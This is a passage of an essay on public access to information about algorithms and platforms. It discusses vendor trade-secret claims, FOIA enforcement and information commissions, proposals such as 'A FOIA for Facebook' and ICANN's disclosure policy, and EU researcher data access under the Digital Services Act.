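An agency may want secrecy as much as its vendor does. When US cities and regions competed for Amazon's second headquarters in 2018, Virginia promised to warn the company about records requests and to withhold as much as the law allowed, according to Stewart and Sanders. A general law can prevent such deals. Connecticut bars public agencies from making contracts that impair the public's right to records. A court there upheld a finding that an agency had broken the state's access law by acquiring a computer system that impeded requests. A 2019 bill in Washington State would have banned nondisclosure provisions in contracts for automated decision systems and required the systems to be open to outside audits.

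The public also needs to see the contract to know what the government negotiated. Canada doesn't guarantee that access. Malone cites the federal contracts for the Moderna and Pfizer COVID-19 vaccines, in which the government redacted the intellectual property provisions and even some section names.

### What vendors have good reason to keep secret

Vendors invest heavily in their products, and a competitor shouldn't be able to get the code by filing an RTI request. In Malone's *Trade Secrets, Big Data, and the Future of Public Interest Litigation*, an intellectual property lawyer says that many companies' main asset is "data, nothing but data", which they mostly protect through trade secrets. If selling to the government meant giving up that asset, some good vendors would probably stop bidding. This is a strong argument against publishing source code and raw training data, but a weak one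 against publishing a system's purpose or error rate, since nobody can rebuild a product from these.

Another concern is that people will game a system once they know how it works. If a tax agency published the exact thresholds that trigger an audit, some people would adjust their returns to stay below them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that gaming can matter but warn that decision-makers also cite it to disguise self-serving behaviour. They would base disclosure duties on the pattern of a system's errors and on the accuracy of its proxies, the measurable stand-ins for what it is meant to assess. The risk of gaming is a poor reason to hide overall error rates, because knowing them doesn't help anyone change their own result.

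Security can also justify withholding code or technical details that would help an attacker, but not from an independent auditor who can examine them confidentially.

Brauneis and Goodman tested how much RTI requests can reveal in practice. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), they filed 42 requests in 23 US states about six predictive programs, and almost none produced enough information for meaningful transparency. Overbroad trade secret claims were part of the problem, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that the public usually needs records of what the agency wanted the algorithm to do and how the agency checked that it worked, rather than the secret code. They also concluded that vendors need to tell the agency enough about how they developed the algorithm. An agency can't release this information in response to an RTI request if nobody recorded it.

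One possible reform is to exclude descriptions of training data and performance statistics from trade secret protection. This would probably require legislation or a contract term, because a vendor with a high error rate can have a commercial reason to hide it. The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a US bill from 2019, came close to this approach for software that analyses criminal evidence. According to Bloch-Wehba, the bill called for standards on public documentation of the software, its training data and its testing methods.

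Performance statistics are already easier to obtain when the government does the testing. Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from someone else, so an agency's own test results should normally fall outside it unless they reveal the vendor's information. Section 20 of Canada's Act goes further. Departments generally cannot use it to withhold the results of product tests carried out by or for the government, which could plausibly include bias tests on purchased software.

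Such statistics would help the public judge a system, but they wouldn't be enough for someone challenging an individual decision. The Houston court found that general information about EVAAS did not solve the due process problem, because teachers still couldn't check their own scores. Sometimes the government can solve this problem by replacing the system. After a federal court stopped West Virginia from using a vendor's secret algorithm to set Medicaid budgets, the state adopted a scoring matrix that it promised to make public. Recipients could then challenge both the information entered about them and how the state applied the matrix.

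## A FOIA for Facebook and the question of who enforces disclosure

The disputes so far have been about software that governments use. In *A FOIA for Facebook*, Karanicolas turns to Facebook, which makes its own decisions about what the public sees, and proposes that it answer requests for information much as a government department does.

### The argument for opening Facebook

Platforms already practise transparency by reporting on themselves, but Karanicolas thinks a natural wish to manage public perceptions affects what they report. Outsiders also want different information. A researcher might need figures on how often moderators remove posts by mistake, while a parents' group might want the company's internal studies of teenage users. Even an honest company can't satisfy everyone with one report, so Karanicolas wants people to be able to request the information they need.

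By 2021, platforms had begun to take responsibility for whether the content they host and amplify is true. Karanicolas argues that this changes what they owe the public, and that they should move from self-reporting to a "quasi-governmental standard" under which data is "open by default".

Facebook would therefore have to process requests from the public. A "Facebook Transparency Board", which Karanicolas calls quasi-independent, would act as an information commission, overseeing disclosure decisions and promoting openness across the company. If a journalist asked for a study of how a change to the news feed affected false health claims, Facebook would have to release it or give a ground for refusal, and the journalist could presumably appeal a refusal to the Board.

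### What happened at ICANN

Karanicolas cites ICANN's disclosure policy as a precedent for asking for disclosure from a private body with an important public function. Under the policy in force at the time, ICANN promised to release documents about its operational activities unless there was "a compelling reason for confidentiality".

Karanicolas knew the faults of this policy well. He helped lead an ICANN working group that drafted a report on transparency (ICANN, 2016), and he wrote the section on the policy. ICANN could extend its 30-day deadline indefinitely, and it only promised to answer "reasonable" requests "to the extent feasible". The policy's public interest override worked in reverse, allowing ICANN to withhold information that no exception covered if it decided that the harm of disclosure outweighed the public interest.

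The section is also much clearer about trade secrets than Karanicolas's later articles. Karanicolas called ICANN's exception for trade secrets and unpublished commercial information "unduly vague, and somewhat circular", since people only request such information because ICANN hasn't published it. The proposed replacement would cover only material whose disclosure would "materially harm" ICANN's commercial, financial or business interests.

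Karanicolas proposed that an outside panel of three members, sitting when needed, hear appeals at ICANN. The Inter-American Development Bank already had such a panel, and its members could not work for the bank until three years after their term ended. ICANN's panel could read any document and order its release. If ICANN could not formally grant that power, Karanicolas said, its governing bodies should commit strongly to respecting the panel's decisions.

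ICANN's *Transparency Sub-Group Final Report and Recommendations* (2018) kept the harm test and the override but dropped the outside panel, sending appeals instead to ICANN's existing process for disputes about its bylaws. ICANN's board approved a revised policy in January 2023. According to ICANN, public comments did not clearly support a larger role for its ombudsman or complaints office, so it only added a reminder that dissatisfied requesters can go to the ombudsman. Under the procedure ICANN (2023) adopted with the policy, ICANN itself weighs the public interest against the harm.

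Domain Name Wire, a trade publication, reported that before the revision, 28% of requests were answered only with citations to public information, and every attempt to have ICANN reconsider a refusal failed. Few people use the policy. ICANN's *DIDP Requests and Responses* lists between one and seven requests a year from 2019 to 2025, many of them from a few regular requesters and lawyers for domain-name companies. ICANN's example shows that a private organisation can accept requests from anyone, but it provides little evidence that the system would work at Facebook's scale. ICANN's record on appeals is a good argument for the panel it rejected.

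### Why Karanicolas and Kwoka prefer a commission to the courts

Karanicolas and Kwoka (2022), in *Overseeing Oversight*, trace FOIA's practical failures to Congress's original decision to leave enforcement to the courts, which very few refusals ever reach.

Kwoka reports in *Needed* that federal agencies processed 1,122,211 requests in the 2023 fiscal year and granted 16% of them in full. Requesters filed only 14,443 appeals, which go to another official in the same agency. They file around 700 to 800 lawsuits a year, fewer than one for every thousand requests, so an official who refuses a request will almost never have to defend the decision to a judge. These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, because some of the requesters who didn't get everything presumably received proper redactions or asked for records that didn't exist.

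Going to court often doesn't help much. Congress told judges to decide FOIA cases without deferring to the agency, but Kwoka argues that in practice they routinely accept the agency's account of the facts and nearly always decline to look at the disputed records. She doesn't blame them, because the cases can involve huge volumes of records that judges lack the expertise to assess. Officials also have little reason to release records, since they can get into trouble for releasing one that causes harm but never for withholding too much. FOIA allows sanctions against individual employees for egregious violations, but nobody has ever used that provision.

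*Overseeing Oversight* compares oversight models around the world. Karanicolas and Kwoka conclude that the strongest models have an independent body, entirely outside the executive branch, that can order agencies to release records. By Kwoka's count, 90 of the 140 countries with access laws allow appeals to an independent administrative body, and in 52 of those countries the body's decisions are binding.

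The power to issue orders matters because it changes who has to go to court. An agency can ignore an ombudsman's advice, which leaves the requester to sue. If a commission issues a binding order, the agency has to obey it or challenge it in court. Even then the agency may not change its habits, as the Canadian prime minister's department has shown.

Kwoka studied Mexico's commission, INAI, created in 2002, most closely. Kwoka spent the 2022-23 academic year in Mexico City expecting to study how INAI decided complaints, but came to think that deciding complaints was only part of its value. INAI's own engineers, for example, built and ran a national online platform for requests.

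Kwoka (2024), in *An Information Commission*, proposes a similar body for the US federal government. It would review more refusals than courts can, lean more towards disclosure, and check agencies' general compliance as well as individual complaints. Kwoka gives the example of a New York Times reporter who received a refusal in 2019 containing an anonymous note from inside the agency, which called the withholding "entirely unjustified" and probably political. Most requesters will never get such a note, but a commission could judge whether a refusal was justified by inspecting the records itself.

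The proposal's weak point is the commission's independence. Kwoka acknowledges that legal protections for independent US agencies are uncertain, but thinks careful design could protect a commission. Sunshine Week's *Sunshine United Network* reports that Mexico's government has shut down INAI despite its strong constitutional protections. Connecticut offers a more hopeful example, because its Freedom of Information Commission was the first independent body with the power to force agencies to release records, and dozens of countries have copied it.

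### Bloch-Wehba's doubts about access law

In *Transparency's AI Problem*, Bloch-Wehba describes faults in FOIA that concern its scope and users more than its enforcement, and argues that government use of AI makes them worse.

Privatisation is the most serious problem. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA received dozens of FOIA requests, but the public could not get the records of United Space Alliance, the contractor with major responsibility for the shuttle. AI extends this problem to much more of government. Researchers who examined 157 uses of AI in federal agencies found that nearly half involved commercial vendors or partnerships with private companies. A strong commission would not solve this, because it can only enforce existing law. Proactive disclosure wouldn't either, unless vendors first had to give agencies the information. Bloch-Wehba therefore wants transparency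 duties to apply directly to vendors, and suggests that governments consider a bidder's openness alongside its price.

Businesses also benefit disproportionately from FOIA. They file the "overwhelming majority" of requests, often to gather commercial intelligence, and can better afford to sue when an agency refuses. A commission would help a tenants' group that can't afford a lawyer, but it would also give companies a cheaper way to appeal. Proactive disclosure does more to reduce businesses' advantage, since everyone gets the record at the same time.

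Bloch-Wehba also accuses technology companies of redefining transparency by promoting technical methods for explaining what a model does while resisting public disclosure and lobbying for trade agreements that protect source code. Even a good explanation of one person's result doesn't show the public how a system treats everyone else. A commission could resist this redefinition because it would apply a legal standard that vendors didn't write, but it could not override a trade agreement.

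FOIA is also largely reactive. The obvious remedy is more proactive disclosure, but that needs enforcement too. FOIA already requires agencies to publish documents such as staff manuals and policy guidance, and Kwoka finds that they routinely break these rules.

Many scholars of algorithms doubt that disclosure helps much when a system is too complex to understand. This is a fair objection to publishing a large machine-learning model and leaving the public to interpret it, but it is weaker for simpler systems and for documents about how well a system works. Bloch-Wehba mentions a case in which litigants used FOIA to obtain a computer model that the Environmental Protection Agency had used to set greenhouse gas policy.

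*A FOIA for Facebook* does answer another of these criticisms. FOIA exposes wrongdoing in government but mostly not in companies, which Bloch-Wehba thinks can make government seem uniquely untrustworthy. If Facebook had to respond to requests too, the public could scrutinise both.

### Is Facebook enough like a government?

Taking responsibility for the truth of content is a weak reason to treat a company like a government. Newspapers check facts too, and few people think this entitles the public to their internal records. A platform could also avoid a transparency duty based on fact-checking by ending its fact-checking. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. By this reasoning, Meta now owes the public less transparency, even though it still decides what billions of people see.

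Karanicolas made better arguments in the draft for ICANN, writing that RTI should apply to private organisations with a fundamentally public purpose, such as privatised water or power companies. Karanicolas also cited Kenya's law, which covers any private body with information that may help someone exercise or protect a right. The comparison with utilities is debatable because people can leave Facebook more easily than they can change their water supplier. Kenya's rule seems more promising because it would cover, for example, records about why Facebook removed a candidate's posts without treating the whole company as a public body.

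In the United States, a law imposing such duties could also conflict with the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the platform X against a California law that required companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the reports were probably unconstitutional compelled speech.

If Facebook adopted the model voluntarily, the Transparency Board would have only the powers Facebook gave it. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* describes this problem at the board that reviews some of Meta's content decisions. That board's jurisdiction depends on consent, it hears few cases, and it probably can't survive without Meta's money. Facebook could bind itself by contract to obey a Transparency Board, but it would still choose the terms. A quasi-independent board also falls short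 of the standard Karanicolas and Kwoka set a year later for governments, which is that commissions should sit entirely outside the executive branch. The bank's ban on hiring former panel members would be a useful minimum.

Privacy is a bigger problem for Facebook than for most government departments because so much of the information it holds is about its users. Under RTI laws, it generally doesn't matter who is asking, so if Facebook had to give a university someone's messages or browsing history, it would have to give them to an advertiser or a stalker too. The request system should therefore be "open by default" only for the company's own conduct, including its moderation rules, error rates and internal research, with an exception to protect personal data.

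A competitor could also request Facebook's ranking formula. The harm-based exception that Karanicolas drafted for ICANN would protect the formula, but Facebook might use the same exception to hide a study showing that its products hurt teenagers, since publishing the study could materially harm its business. Only a public interest override would prevent this, and Facebook has a conflict of interest in applying one. That conflict is the strongest argument for an outside board with real power.

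### Access for researchers instead of everyone

The European Union avoids some of these problems by restricting who can request data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also be studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, or how the platform responds to those risks.

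A national regulator vets the researchers and sends their request for data to the platform. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. Researchers have to publish their results free of charge.

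This is much stronger than a voluntary board, because the platform has a legal duty to comply and does not choose who hears its objections. Vetting also makes it possible to share sensitive data that should not be public. But a local reporter who wants a single internal study can't use the procedure. González-Bailón, in *The Need to Make Content Moderation Transparent*, supports mandates of this kind but cautions that it was not yet clear whether platforms would fully comply. She adds that the United States has no similar mandate.

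The proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would also have relied on approved researchers. The National Science Foundation and a new office in the Federal Trade Commission would have run the scheme and set privacy standards. Harper (2022) objected in testimony to the Senate that people lose privacy when someone overrides their judgments about what to share. Vetting researchers doesn't fully answer this objection, since users would not have chosen to share their data with them.

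A call for "a FOIA-like system for Big Tech", published on the website of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, is closer to Karanicolas's proposal. Under the Shorenstein version, companies would have to publish certain information proactively, including frequently requested records. Researchers, journalists and policymakers could request more if their requests fitted predefined public-interest categories. The categories might keep out competitors looking for business intelligence, but they could also exclude a request about a problem nobody had foreseen.

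| Model | Who can ask | For what | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A FOIA for Facebook* | Anyone | Information the company holds, with exceptions | Not if platforms adopt it voluntarily, as ICANN did |
| ICANN's policy | Anyone | Documents about ICANN's activities, with exceptions | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers | Data for research on systemic risks | Yes |
| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Approved researchers | Data for approved projects | Yes, if Congress passed it |
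| Shorenstein Center proposal | Researchers, journalists and policymakers | Information in predefined categories | Yes, if legislators adopted it |

The European model and Karanicolas's could be combined. Approved researchers would get sensitive data under strict controls, and anyone could request the company's policies, error rates and internal studies. In Europe, the regulators who already handle researchers' applications could also hear the public's appeals, but they would need a new law.
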